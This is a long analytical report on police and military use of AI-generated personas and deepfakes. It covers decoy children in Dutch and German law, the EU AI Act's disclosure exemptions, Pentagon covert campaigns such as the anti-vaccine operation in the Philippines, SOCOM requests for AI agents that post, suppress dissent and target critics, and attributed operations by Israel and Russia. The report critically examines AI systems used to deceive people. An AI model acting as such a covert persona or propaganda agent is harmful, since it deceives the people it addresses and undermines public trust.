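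The rule has not ended the technique. In *R v Mack*, decided the same year, the court upheld a murder conviction that was based on similar confessions. The accused had good prospects of lawful work, faced no threats, and had led an officer to a fire pit containing the victim's remains.

The operation against Hart cost about 413,000 Canadian dollars, which is somewhat less, after currency conversion, than Pinal County paid for up to fifty personas. Software can't meet a suspect in person, but it can act as his only friend every night for months at almost no extra cost. American law has no presumption like Canada's. In *Illinois v. Perkins* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an undercover officer posing as a prisoner need not give *Miranda* warnings, which leaves the general voluntariness test as the suspect's protection.

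Under a version of *Hart* for AI personas, courts would presume that a confession to a persona is inadmissible unless the prosecution produces the complete conversation, including the persona's instructions, and shows that other evidence supports the confession. Judges could apply this rule more easily than the original because they would have every message instead of officers' recollections of the scenes they staged. It would not protect the protester, though, because police who only want to know what she thinks don't need to use her words in court.

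## European laws that permit synthetic bait and exempt police from labelling

American police needed no new law to post an age-altered photograph of a detective or to buy a set of AI personas, though a judge may ask whether they went too far if a case reaches court. The Netherlands and Germany have instead passed laws that deal with artificial children. Since August 2026 the European Union has required labels on deepfakes and required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but it exempts uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.

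### Sweetie

The best-known artificial child is Sweetie, a lifelike computer animation of a ten-year-old Filipina that predated today's generative AI. The children's rights charity Terre des Hommes created it in Amsterdam in 2013 to expose men who pay children in poor countries to perform sexual acts on webcams, according to the Inquirer's *'Virtual' 10-year-old Filipina snares 1,000 webcam sex tourists* (2013). The Independent reports that four researchers spent ten weeks in chat rooms posing as Filipina girls and used the animation for webcam chats.

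About 20,000 men made contact with the computer-generated child, and 1,000 of them offered money (PBS's *Computer-generated child used to catch 1,000 online predators* (2013)). The researchers identified the thousand, partly from social media. According to Terre des Hommes' *Webcam Child Sex Tourism*, they came from more than 71 countries, and the charity gave its video footage to the police.

The first conviction came in Brisbane in October 2014. Scott Robert Hansen, a registered sex offender, had asked the girl whether she was really nine and then performed a sex act on camera. He pleaded guilty to three charges and also admitted having images of real child abuse on his computer. The judge considered it legally sufficient that Hansen had believed the girl was nine, according to HuffPost UK's *Australian Convicted For Web Sex With Fake 'Sweetie' CGI Child*. HuffPost UK reports a 12-month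 correction order, while The Daily Beast's *1st Conviction in Fake Girl Sex Sting* (2014) reports a two-year prison sentence that he was not expected to serve. Both may be right, since there were three charges.

Terre des Hommes also reported arrests in Poland and the United States, but few other convictions became widely known. One obstacle was that approaching a virtual child is a crime in only some countries, as legal experts concluded in Universiteit Leiden's *Virtual girl leads to arrest of online child abusers* (2016). The images on Hansen's computer, however, would have been evidence against him almost anywhere.

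### The Dutch decoy clause

In September 2012, a year before Sweetie, a court in The Hague ruled on a man who had proposed sex to a police officer he took for a 13-year-old boy. It held that he had committed no offence, because the Dutch grooming law required a victim who really was under sixteen. As a result, the national prosecution service, the Openbaar Ministerie (2014), stopped the use of decoys. The Openbaar Ministerie (2015) advised that catching groomers had become almost impossible in practice.

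The Computer Crime Act III, in force since 1 March 2019, closed the gap. The bill at first covered contact with "someone who poses" as a minor. Two members of parliament, Tellegen and Van Toorenburg, proposed that it expressly cover virtual children (*Amendement van de leden Tellegen en Van Toorenburg*, 2016). They cited a Dutch ruling on bait bicycles, which police leave out to catch thieves, and argued that bait does not by itself lead a suspect to do anything he did not already intend.

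After their change, the grooming offence covered a man who proposed a sexual meeting to anyone posing as under sixteen, "whether or not with a technical device, including a virtual creation" of such a child. He also had to take some step towards the meeting, and the maximum sentence was two years. A parallel clause, with a maximum of four years, covered luring under-18s into sexual acts.

The words about a virtual creation were in force for five years. Since July 2024, Article 251 of the criminal code, printed in Staatsblad's *Wet seksuele misdrijven* (2024), has instead covered "a person who poses as a child under the age of sixteen". It also covers intrusive sexual chat in which nobody proposes a meeting. In its explanatory memorandum to the Tweede Kamer, the government wrote that officers could still pose as minors, including by using a virtual creation.

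The article probably covers an officer who types behind an AI-generated face. Whether it covers a chatbot that runs on its own is less certain, because it requires a "person" who poses. A defence lawyer could argue that software is not a person, and the prosecution would reply that the officer who set up the chatbot is posing through it.

Under the memorandum, prosecutors decide whether and how to use a decoy, without needing a judge's approval. Officers may not induce a suspect to commit acts other than those he already intended. Dutch lawyers call this rule the Tallon criterion, after a 1979 Supreme Court case.

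Police have hardly used the power. Van Uden, Nijhuis and van der Meer (2025), in *Evaluatie Wet Computercriminaliteit III*, counted 150 prosecutions under either of the two offences between March 2019 and April 2024, and knew of only one that involved a police decoy. In that case, decided in Rotterdam in 2021, a man advertised for a paid date with a 16-year-old girl and offered the decoy 100 euros. His lawyer argued that the decoy had approached him and suggested the sexual acts. The court rejected the argument because his advertisement had invited young girls to reply, and he carried on after the decoy told him her age. In 2025 another court convicted a man who thought he had arranged to have sex with a 15-year-old boy.

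Neither case seems to have involved an AI-generated child, though one could have helped. Officers told van Uden and colleagues that they struggled to find photographs for a believable profile, and one officer had searched the police organisation for a stock of fake profiles.

Staff time was the larger obstacle. A national police team tested invented profiles on a legal website, and an officer recalled about 700 conversations with men in two weeks. Hardly any of the men said that 13 was too young. The team stopped using decoys because the trial had produced far more potential cases than the team could investigate. AI personas could hold many more conversations, but officers would still have to identify and arrest the men, and prosecutors already had a backlog of cases with real victims.

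Private decoys have been more common. Van Uden and colleagues found eight grooming cases built by self-appointed paedophile hunters. The Dutch judges' association had warned of this while the law was being drafted. The defence law firm Cleerdin Hamer Advocaten titled a 2020 piece *Pedojagers hebben de wet aan hun zijde* ("Paedophile hunters have the law on their side"). The law does not protect them completely, however. In one case an appeal court acquitted the defendant because the hunter had put needless pressure on him and it was unclear who had first proposed a meeting.

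### Germany's artificial abuse images

Closed forums for trading child abuse images usually require new members to upload some, and to keep doing so to stay in. German detectives call this the *Keuschheitsprobe*, or chastity test. Police could not lawfully upload such images, and their union, the BDK, wanted them to be able to use artificial ones once there were clear rules.

A German law that took effect in March 2020 allowed synthetic bait by amending § 184b of the Criminal Code and adding § 110d to the Code of Criminal Procedure. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2020), the report of the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, sets out the conditions for its use and the reasons for them.

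The images may not show anything that really happened, and officers may not make them from a photograph or film of a child or teenager. This rules out collages and disguised photographs, but the committee expressly allowed AI-generated pictures. It reasoned that an image generator is trained before the image is produced, so the training pictures are not part of the result. The condition therefore does not stop police from using a model trained on pictures of real children.

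Officers may produce and share the images only within a criminal investigation, and only if other methods, such as seizing computers, would be hopeless or much harder. A court must consent in writing and set a time limit, and the application must show that the officers have had thorough preparation. In an emergency, police may begin with only a prosecutor's consent, but they must stop unless a court agrees within three working days.

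The power had broad support in the committee, including from the Greens, who stressed that the state should not commit crimes to solve crimes but were persuaded by practitioners' testimony at a public hearing. The main dispute was over another part of the bill, which made it a crime to attempt to groom a "child" who is really an adult. A cybercrime prosecutor had told the Bundestag that offenders were escaping punishment only because they had been writing to an officer or a bot. The liberal FDP objected that contact with a police officer harms no child. It also predicted, consistent with Hansen's case, that prosecutors would usually drop the charge because the attempt would lead them to more serious offences.

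It is unclear how often German police have used artificial images. There seem to be no public figures on court approvals, and no well-known prosecution has depended on such an image.

The main objection to the power is that police add to the supply of abuse images, and so may increase the demand they are trying to reduce. The committee accepted that producing and sharing such images always carries some danger, so it wanted a judge to check each operation. It replied that no child is abused to make the images, and that catching forum members shrinks the market for pictures of real abuse. The exemption also applies only to investigators, so the images remain illegal for everyone else. This answer is reasonable if a few uploads help police to close a forum, but weak if officers keep uploading for months without making arrests.

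American practice shows that the alternative can be worse. In 2015 the FBI seized an abuse forum called Playpen and ran it from a government server for about two weeks to identify its users. During that time, users could still access real abuse images. No statute set conditions for such an operation, and judges mostly considered it after defendants challenged their prosecutions.

The Left party raised a more practical doubt, asking whether the law would put offenders on their guard. This worry has become more serious now that anyone can use an image generator to make a realistic picture. An upload reveals little about who sent it, and forum administrators may start to demand proof that no generator can supply. If they ask for evidence of new abuse, the German power will be useless, because police can never provide it.

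### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out disclosure duties for "providers", which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and "deployers", which use them in their work.

| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Exemption for fighting crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers | Design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious | Systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, with safeguards for third parties. It does not cover systems the public uses to report crimes |
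| 2 | Providers | Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated audio, images, video and text | Systems authorised by law for the same purposes |
| 3 | Deployers | Tell people when software is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits | Systems permitted by law to detect, prevent or investigate crime, with safeguards |
| 4 | Deployers | Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Uses authorised by law for the same purposes as in paragraph 1 |

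Paragraph 5 requires the information to be clear and to reach people no later than their first contact with the system. Paragraph 6 leaves other legal duties in place, and paragraph 7 encourages codes of practice on detecting and labelling AI-generated content.

All of these duties now apply. The EU postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which will cover some police software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this change did not alter the substance of the transparency duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cobalt, generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

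The Act does not define "authorised by law". The exemption lifts the duty to disclose but does not authorise deception, so police need that authority from another law. Germany's rules on artificial abuse images clearly provide it when police meet their conditions. A German detective who showed a suspect a deepfake during questioning could not rely on the exemption, because German law forbids that deception.

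The Dutch position is less clear because Article 251 defines what the suspect may not do, while the officer relies on general police duties. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU country, requires laws that interfere with private life to be clear enough for people to foresee how the authorities may use them. General duties may be enough for a short chat with someone who answers a decoy's profile, but using a persona to befriend a suspect for months would need a more specific legal basis. One example is the Dutch power to systematically gather information undercover, which requires a prosecutor's order.

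Under the marking rule, if an officer makes a decoy's face with an ordinary commercial generator, the file should carry a mark that a suspicious target could detect. Police will want a generator that omits the mark, and its provider will want to know which law allows that.

It is also debatable whether an invented child is legally a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. Sweetie resembled no particular girl, but a court might find that a realistic child in a bedroom resembles existing people and places. If so, a charity that repeated the operation with AI would probably have to label her as AI-made, because the exemption requires legal authority.

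The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The ban on inciting the offence

European police may not create a crime, even under a written power. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two plain-clothes officers asked a small-time dealer to find them heroin, which led them to Francisco Teixeira de Castro, who had no criminal record and was not under investigation. He kept no heroin at home but obtained some from someone else when the officers offered to buy 20 grams. A Portuguese court sentenced him to six years in prison.

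The European Court of Human Rights held by eight votes to one that his trial had been unfair from the outset. The officers had incited the offence rather than investigating "in an essentially passive manner", and nothing suggested that he would have committed it without them. The Court also noted that no judge had supervised the operation.

Later rulings made the limit more exact. In *Bannikova v. Russia* (2010) the Court listed signs of pressure, including repeating an offer after a refusal and appealing to the target's compassion. The informer in *Sherman* did both, and a persona that writes to a lonely man every week could do the same without any officer noticing. In *Furcht v. Germany* (2014) the Court held that a shorter sentence does not make up for incitement, so national courts must exclude the evidence or take a step with a similar effect.

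American entrapment law would probably have protected Teixeira de Castro too, since it is hard to show that a man with no record or stock of drugs was ready to deal. The rules differ more at the start of an operation. American police need no prior suspicion to approach someone, whereas the European court asks whether police had good reason to suspect the target and treats clear authorisation and supervision as evidence of a fair operation.

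Advance approval matters most for people who never face trial. None of the men in the Dutch pilot of invented profiles is known to have been prosecuted, so no court has reviewed those 700 conversations. Only someone who approves an operation in advance can limit whom a decoy contacts and require it to stop after a refusal. Dutch law assigns that approval to prosecutors, who also decide whether to bring charges. In Germany, § 110d requires a judge's approval only for synthetic child abuse images, so an officer could use an AI-generated picture of a clothed child as bait without it.

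## The Pentagon's fake accounts and its search for deepfake tools

The EU's AI Act exempts military uses, so it would not stop an army from using AI to pose as foreign civilians. The U.S. military was using fake social media accounts by 2010, according to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). Researchers, platforms and journalists have since exposed parts of this work. They have also found documents in which special operations commands asked industry for deepfake tools, but these requests are much weaker evidence than a finding that the military has used such tools.

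### The accounts removed in 2022

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts and gave part of the data to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Their report, *Unheard Voice* (2022), describes a series of covert campaigns that promoted American interests and attacked Russia, China and Iran over almost five years. The campaigns targeted readers in Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East.

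Twitter's data covered 146 accounts and almost 300,000 tweets, though some of it came from an openly American messaging programme. Meta's covered 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. The Central Asian campaign included ten sham news outlets, one of which promised to debunk myths about the region. Some personas had faces made by a GAN, an early type of AI image generator. Such faces are useful to propagandists because there is no original photograph for a suspicious reader to find, as there is when a photograph is stolen.

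The accounts drew little attention. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a link to the U.S. military. Two videos from the sham outlets reached hundreds of thousands of views, though one was about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

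The researchers did not name an operator. Twitter gave the "presumptive countries of origin" as the United States and Great Britain, and Meta named only the United States. Lawfare, a national security law publication, later recounted a Washington Post report that both companies had previously contacted the Pentagon about fake accounts they believed were linked to the military. In November 2022, Meta said its investigation had found links to people associated with the U.S. military. That finding did not establish who gave the orders.

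Pentagon spokesman Pat Ryder neither confirmed nor denied that the military ran the accounts, Malay Mail (2022) reported. But Colin Kahl, the undersecretary of defence for policy, had already told the commands that conduct psychological operations online to account for all their activities within weeks, according to Nakashima's *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations*.

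### The campaign against China's vaccine

The most serious operation stayed secret until June 2024. It began in spring 2020, when Chinese officials were claiming without evidence that an American service member might have brought Covid to Wuhan, and China was offering poorer countries masks and a future vaccine. Jonathan Braga, the general commanding U.S. special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed for a counterattack. At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. The Pentagon overrode them under a secret 2019 order from Defence Secretary Mark Esper that let commanders bypass the State Department in psychological operations against China and Russia.

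Soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, posed as Filipinos online. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on Twitter, now X, that matched former officials' descriptions. Almost all were created in summer 2020 and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". They disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, the first to become available in the Philippines. The known posts used text, stock images and memes, and Reuters did not report any deepfakes.

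U.S. Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own version for Muslim readers. Its accounts claimed that China's vaccine contained pork gelatin and so might be forbidden under Islamic law. Sinovac has said it used no pig material, and many religious authorities said that even a vaccine containing gelatin would be permissible because it saves lives. Twitter's investigators traced more than 150 of these accounts to Central Command and its contractors.

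In summer 2020, Facebook warned the Pentagon that Facebook's staff had easily spotted the accounts. The military replied that many of the accounts were used for counterterrorism and asked Facebook to leave them up. It also promised to stop the Covid messages but did not. Facebook executives then complained to the new Biden administration, whose National Security Council ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messaging in spring 2021, but some deceptive posts about Covid continued into that summer.

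A senior defence official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine. The official said an internal review in late 2021 had uncovered the campaign, along with other messaging "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective, and that the review intensified after the 2022 report on the fake accounts. The Pentagon then withdrew parts of Esper's order. Commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the target country, and the rules restrict messages aimed at whole populations.

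A person with direct knowledge of the review told Reuters it also concluded that military leaders had too little control over their contractors, and that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had done too little to hide where the accounts came from. AI-generated personas would help hide the accounts' origins but could make contractors harder to control. In February 2024, General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

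### What the special operations commands asked for

In October 2022, a month after Kahl ordered his audit, U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM) added a section on psychological operations to its published list of desired technology. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023), SOCOM asked for "next generation" deepfake videos for influence operations. It also wanted to take over internet-connected devices in people's homes to learn which messages those people would accept.

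In a later list, the Joint Special Operations Command, a secretive part of SOCOM, asked for fake people to use on social media. Each was to have several facial expressions, photographs of identity-document quality, and "selfie" videos with matching fake backgrounds that platforms' algorithms could not detect. The Intercept (2024) reported that the stated purpose was to gather information from public online forums. That is spying rather than persuasion, but operators could also use such personas to argue in those forums.

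In a third document, described in The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025), SOCOM requested a team of AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks with little human instruction, to monitor online discussion, reply to posts and "suppress dissenting arguments". Planners would first test campaigns on simulated people and simulated societies. SOCOM also wanted the software to be able to access the profiles, networks and systems of people trying to discredit its messages, and to use what it learned to write messages aimed at them. A SOCOM spokesman, Dan Lessard, replied that Pentagon policy requires human oversight of AI and that the command's online operations do not target the American public.

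The Intercept did not identify a contract for any of these tools. SOCOM expected to buy the items on the third list over the next five to seven years, but items on a wish list may never be built.

| Date | What is on record | Request, contract or use |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | Fake accounts, some with AI-generated faces, in a network that Meta linked to people associated with the U.S. military | Use |
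| October 2022 | SOCOM seeks deepfake videos for influence operations | Request |
| February 2024 | General Dynamics IT wins $493 million for clandestine influence services | Contract, not known to include deepfakes |
| 2024 | Joint Special Operations Command seeks synthetic personas | Request |
| 2025 | SOCOM seeks AI agents that post, reply and target critics | Request |
| 2026 | AI-made material appears on La Tilde, a news site | Use, with the sponsor in small print |

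La Tilde publishes in Spanish and English for Latin American readers. It mixes personal finance tips with praise for American military operations, including the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America*, reports that AI-detection software flagged several articles and that an image's file name still contained part of the prompt. A promotional video showed a newspaper with a nonsense headline. The site's "About" page discloses U.S. government funding but does not mention the military. A defence official told Biddle that the site belongs to the special operations command for Latin America. That command's spokesman replied only with the text of the "About" page, while U.S. Southern Command, the regional command above it, denied any association.

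Two similar sites, Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News, publish in Arabic and Farsi as well as English, according to The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026). A Lawfare analysis describes the wider network as semi-overt and as a successor to older military news sites. Readers can find the sponsor if they look, so these sites are less deceptive than a soldier posing as a Filipino. But most readers won't look, and posts shared on social media omit the sponsor's disclosure.

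The Pentagon asked Congress for more than $209 million for psychological operations in fiscal 2026, according to the magazine Reason (2025).

Officials also describe the same technology as a danger. In August 2026, a special operations leader warned that AI-enabled deception threatens future operations and makes a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026).

### Who has to approve a covert campaign

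American law treats a hidden campaign differently depending on which agency runs it. The main statute, 50 U.S.C. § 3093, covers covert action, defined as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad when the government intends to hide its role. The president must sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. Except in extraordinary circumstances, he must report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees before the action begins. Reuters reported that in 2019 President Trump authorised the CIA to use false online identities to turn Chinese opinion against the Chinese government. That kind of operation normally requires a finding.

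A fake Filipino account seems to fit the definition too. But the statute exempts traditional military activities, and in the 2020 defence authorisation act, passed in December 2019, Congress counted clandestine military operations in the information environment as traditional and allowed them even outside areas of active hostilities. In military usage, a "clandestine" operation hides its existence and a "covert" one hides its sponsor. The distinction means little for a fake account, because an account that is exposed has still served its purpose if its sponsor stays hidden.

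As a result, the same account may need the president's signature if the CIA runs it but not if the Pentagon does. The 2019 law requires the defence secretary to brief the congressional defence committees every quarter on clandestine information operations, but those briefings cover what the military has already done. A campaign against a vaccine could run for nearly three months before a scheduled briefing covered it.

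### Messages that reach Americans

Section 3093 also forbids covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". The military's clandestine campaigns fall outside the definition of covert action, so this ban doesn't cover them, but other limits do. Another statute, 10 U.S.C. § 2241a, bars the Pentagon from spending money on propaganda within the United States unless a law specifically authorises it, and Pentagon policy forbids targeting Americans with psychological operations.

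People often cite the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 instead. It restricted domestic distribution of material that the State Department and, later, the government's international broadcasters made for foreign audiences. Congress relaxed the act in 2012, which an essay in Small Wars Journal describes as the moment "the firewall dropped". But the change did not apply to the Pentagon, so it did not legalize military propaganda aimed at Americans.

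Material aimed at foreign audiences is a harder problem because it can also reach Americans, and the limits depend mainly on whom the government means to reach. The 2020 tweets told readers in Tagalog not to trust a vaccine from China, and more than a million and a half people in the United States speak Tagalog at home. A man in Manila could have shared one of the tweets with his sister, a nurse in California, who might have passed it on to patients without knowing that an American soldier or contractor had written it. Reuters found no evidence that the campaign targeted Americans, and her reading the tweet would not have changed that. Automatic translation now means that Americans who don't speak Tagalog can read such posts too.

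The people most likely to discredit a fake network include American researchers like those at Stanford who analysed the 2022 accounts. Software that followed SOCOM's 2025 request literally would read these researchers' profiles and write messages to influence them. SOCOM's assurance about the American public would be more convincing if the request had excluded such researchers.

Techdirt's *Cool Cool Cool* (2026) recounts an August 2026 Washington Post report that the Pentagon had given undisclosed roles to several conservative veterans with large followings on X, who defended the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and attacked his critics. It is unclear whether the Pentagon paid them, and the department did not comment. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Education Department had broken a ban on propaganda by paying a commentator,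 Armstrong Williams, to promote its policy without ensuring that he disclosed the payments. If the Pentagon's influencers were paid to post, that precedent would be a serious legal obstacle. Nobody has suggested that their posts were AI-generated.

### Whether covert influence is worth it

Defenders of these operations point to what rivals do. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the research organisation RAND, told The Intercept that China and Russia already run influence campaigns with AI at scale and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses". An essay published by West Point's Modern War Institute disputes that the military is hypocritical to seek deepfakes after warning about them. *Channeling Augustus*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses using AI agents in American offensive information operations.

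The other main argument for these operations is that they are cheaper and less deadly than combat. The $209 million budget request is roughly the price of two F-35 fighter jets, and a false post kills nobody directly. If a fake message persuades enemy soldiers to leave a position, it may save lives on both sides. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, said he would not be very concerned if foreign soldiers wrongly believed that a raid was coming on Wednesday by helicopter instead of Tuesday by boat. Misleading soldiers about a raid is very different from telling a whole population not to trust a vaccine.

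The comparison with force is fair only if the operation works and replaces force. The 2022 network gained almost no audience. AI could make such campaigns cheaper and more fluent, and The Intercept cites a 2024 study in which text from language models persuaded Americans nearly as well as real covert propaganda. But the researchers gave participants the text to read, and a real campaign would first have to find readers. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) still considers it an open question whether AI-made foreign campaigns change public opinion. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, expects AI to make them "stupider, not more effective", partly because a chatbot may tell planners what they already believe about a country they don't understand.

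Rivals' campaigns, including the AI-assisted ones traced to China and Russia, do not show that the United States must run deceptive campaigns either. It can expose fake networks, or it can publish its arguments under its own name, as it did with the two most popular accounts in Twitter's data.

The vaccine campaign is the strongest evidence against covert influence, though nobody has measured the harm it did. In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million, and President Rodrigo Duterte threatened to jail people who refused. Esperanza Cabral, a former health secretary, told Reuters she was sure that many people had died of Covid unnecessarily. She was speaking about the country's distrust of the vaccine, which the campaign fed but did not create. Filipinos were already wary after a controversy over a dengue vaccine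 introduced in 2016. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the military's posts. If the campaign dissuaded a few thousand people from getting vaccinated, the national figures would not show it, but some of them could have died as a result.

Covert campaigns can do further harm when they are exposed. The CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. When the ruse became public, it provoked a backlash against an unrelated polio campaign, including attacks on health workers. American officials who urge Filipinos to accept a vaccine in the next pandemic will have to contend with what the Pentagon did during the last one. *The Case Against Covert Western Propaganda* (Uren, 2022) argues that liberal democracies should not run covert social media campaigns at all. That conclusion is persuasive for campaigns that tell civilians false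 things about their health.

### A review before the government uses a deepfake

In *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, published by the Brookings Institution in January 2023, Daniel Byman, Chongyang Gao, Chris Meserole and V.S. Subrahmanian proposed a middle course, a "Deepfakes Equities Process" modelled on the way the U.S. government decides whether to disclose a software flaw it has discovered or keep it for spying. In that process, officials from the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon have to argue their case to departments such as State, Commerce and Homeland Security, which deal with the consequences if the flaw harms ordinary users. Similarly, officials who want to use a deepfake to fool an enemy commander would have to argue their case to officials who need the public to believe genuine government videos.

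In the 2024 CSIS paper *Government Use of Deepfakes*, Byman, Subrahmanian and Daniel Linna set out the questions such a group should ask: how well the deepfake is likely to work, who will see it, what harm it could do, whether it is legal, who or what it targets, what it is meant to achieve, and whether anyone could trace it to the government. They thought democracies should generally avoid deepfakes but allowed for rare exceptions.

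Some critics would reject the exceptions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the synthetic personas have no legitimate use besides deception and that American use will embolden other militaries. A review might also make the practice look respectable. Meserole is closer to this view than the proposal suggests. He told The Intercept that the Pentagon should not fight fire with fire, and that any use of deepfakes in targeted operations needs review and oversight.

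The vaccine campaign shows two weaknesses in the proposal. The State Department took part in that decision, but the Pentagon overrode it. A review in which diplomats can only give an opinion would have produced the same result, so an objecting department needs a veto or the right to take the dispute to the White House. The campaign also used no known deepfakes, so a process limited to deepfakes would have missed it.

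A committee can carefully review one fake video of a foreign general, but it can't read thousands of replies that AI agents write every hour. It would have to approve the programme instead, including its intended audience, the subjects it must avoid (such as vaccines) and the date approval expires. The U.S. government does not appear to have adopted such a process, and the post-2021 Pentagon rules that Reuters described are the nearest equivalent.

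### What AI companies let governments do

A military that buys access to a commercial model also needs the supplier's permission, at least in principle. In June 2024, Anthropic announced that it would relax its usage policy for selected government agencies so that they could, for example, use its Claude models to identify other states' covert influence campaigns. It kept its restrictions on disinformation campaigns for those agencies. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited national security or intelligence uses without the company's review and approval. OpenAI could therefore approve influence work, and outsiders have no way to see what it has approved.

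The Pentagon has pushed against such limits. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI's announced agreement with the department included limits on the same subjects. The public dispute did not cover propaganda aimed at foreigners. An "any lawful use" contract would permit a campaign like the one in the Philippines if government lawyers considered it lawful, as they evidently did in 2020.

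Companies also cannot supervise a model that runs on someone else's computers. Meta publishes its Llama models for download, and in November 2024 it exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use. A contractor could run such a model on a closed network, where Meta would not see the prompts. Meta would see the resulting personas only if they appeared on Facebook, where its investigators caught the Pentagon's earlier ones.

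## AI-made influence operations traced to Israel, Russia and China

A senior American defence official eventually acknowledged the Pentagon's vaccine campaign. Governments rarely admit to such operations, so researchers usually have to work out who ran one from the traces it left and say how confident they are in the attribution. The attributions to Israel, Russia and China draw on very different evidence, including the timing of posts, leaked company files, unpublished intelligence and the prompts that operators typed into ChatGPT.

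### A fake video of the strike on Evin prison

On 23 June 2025, ten days after Israel began a twelve-day war with Iran, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Iranian authorities said 80 people died. Human Rights Watch found that the strikes took place between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. At 12:05 p.m. an X account called @KarNiloufar posted an AI-generated video that appeared to show an explosion at the prison gate. Several international news outlets published it as genuine before BBC Persian called it a fabrication. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, also reposted it.

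*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) traced the account to a network of more than 50 fake profiles, which it named PRISONBREAK. Most of the researchers work at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. Almost all the accounts were created in 2023 but posted almost nothing before January 2025. About half had registered with the same uncommon email domain. The operators mostly used X's desktop version, during Middle Eastern office hours. This is strong evidence that a professional team ran the network.

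At 12:36, eighteen minutes after the last strike, the accounts began urging people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, saying the area was safe. Nobody is known to have gone, and Iranian security forces took control of the site that afternoon. Earlier in the war the network had posted an apparently AI-made video of a riot at a cash machine and invented a BBC Persian article about officials fleeing the country. In August it shared a music video in which AI likenesses of three Iranian singers whom the regime had imprisoned performed a well-known protest song, with new words that called for revolution.

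Fittarelli and colleagues thought the network's most likely operator was an Israeli agency, or a contractor under its close supervision. They gave the United States a "medium-high" likelihood and any other government a low one, but wrote that they could not conclusively attribute the network to anyone.

The researchers mainly argue that only someone who knew about the strike in advance could have had the video ready. Taken alone, this argument is weaker than it sounds, because the video appeared 48 minutes after the first bomb and current software can generate a short clip in a few minutes. They concede that a skilled team might have made it that quickly. Sa'ar's repost is weak evidence, since the video fooled journalists too. The posting hours also fit Eastern Europe and parts of East Africa.

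Within an hour of the last strike, the network had a second, professionally edited video about the prison. Its messages followed the Israeli campaign from the first day of bombing, and it promoted an openly pro-Israeli account with an AI-generated presenter. Together, the evidence makes Israel the probable operator but does not prove it. X could check the login records, but it had not replied to the researchers when they published.

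The Israeli news site Ynet covered the findings in *How an alleged Israeli AI influence campaign attempted to ignite revolution*, but the Israeli government does not appear to have commented on them publicly. According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims*, the Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker exposed a separate operation at about the same time. Their reporting makes it more plausible that Israel runs such campaigns but is not evidence that Israel ran the one Ynet covered.

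### Russia's staged witnesses

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian group that specialises in false testimony on video. Someone who claims to be a witness or whistleblower accuses a politician on camera. An obscure account posts the clip, a sham news site reports it as fact, and influencers with real followers pass it on. Many of these videos use no AI. In September 2024 an actress claimed that Kamala Harris, then running for president, had left her paralysed in a hit-and-run. A month later another video showed a man apparently tearing up Pennsylvania ballots marked for Donald Trump, and American agencies said within about a day that Russians had made it.

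Other videos appear to be synthetic. In an October 2024 video, a man using the name of a former pupil of Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, accused Walz of abusing him. The real former pupil told the Washington Post he was not the man in the video. Researchers suspected a deepfake, but the man could also have been a hired lookalike.

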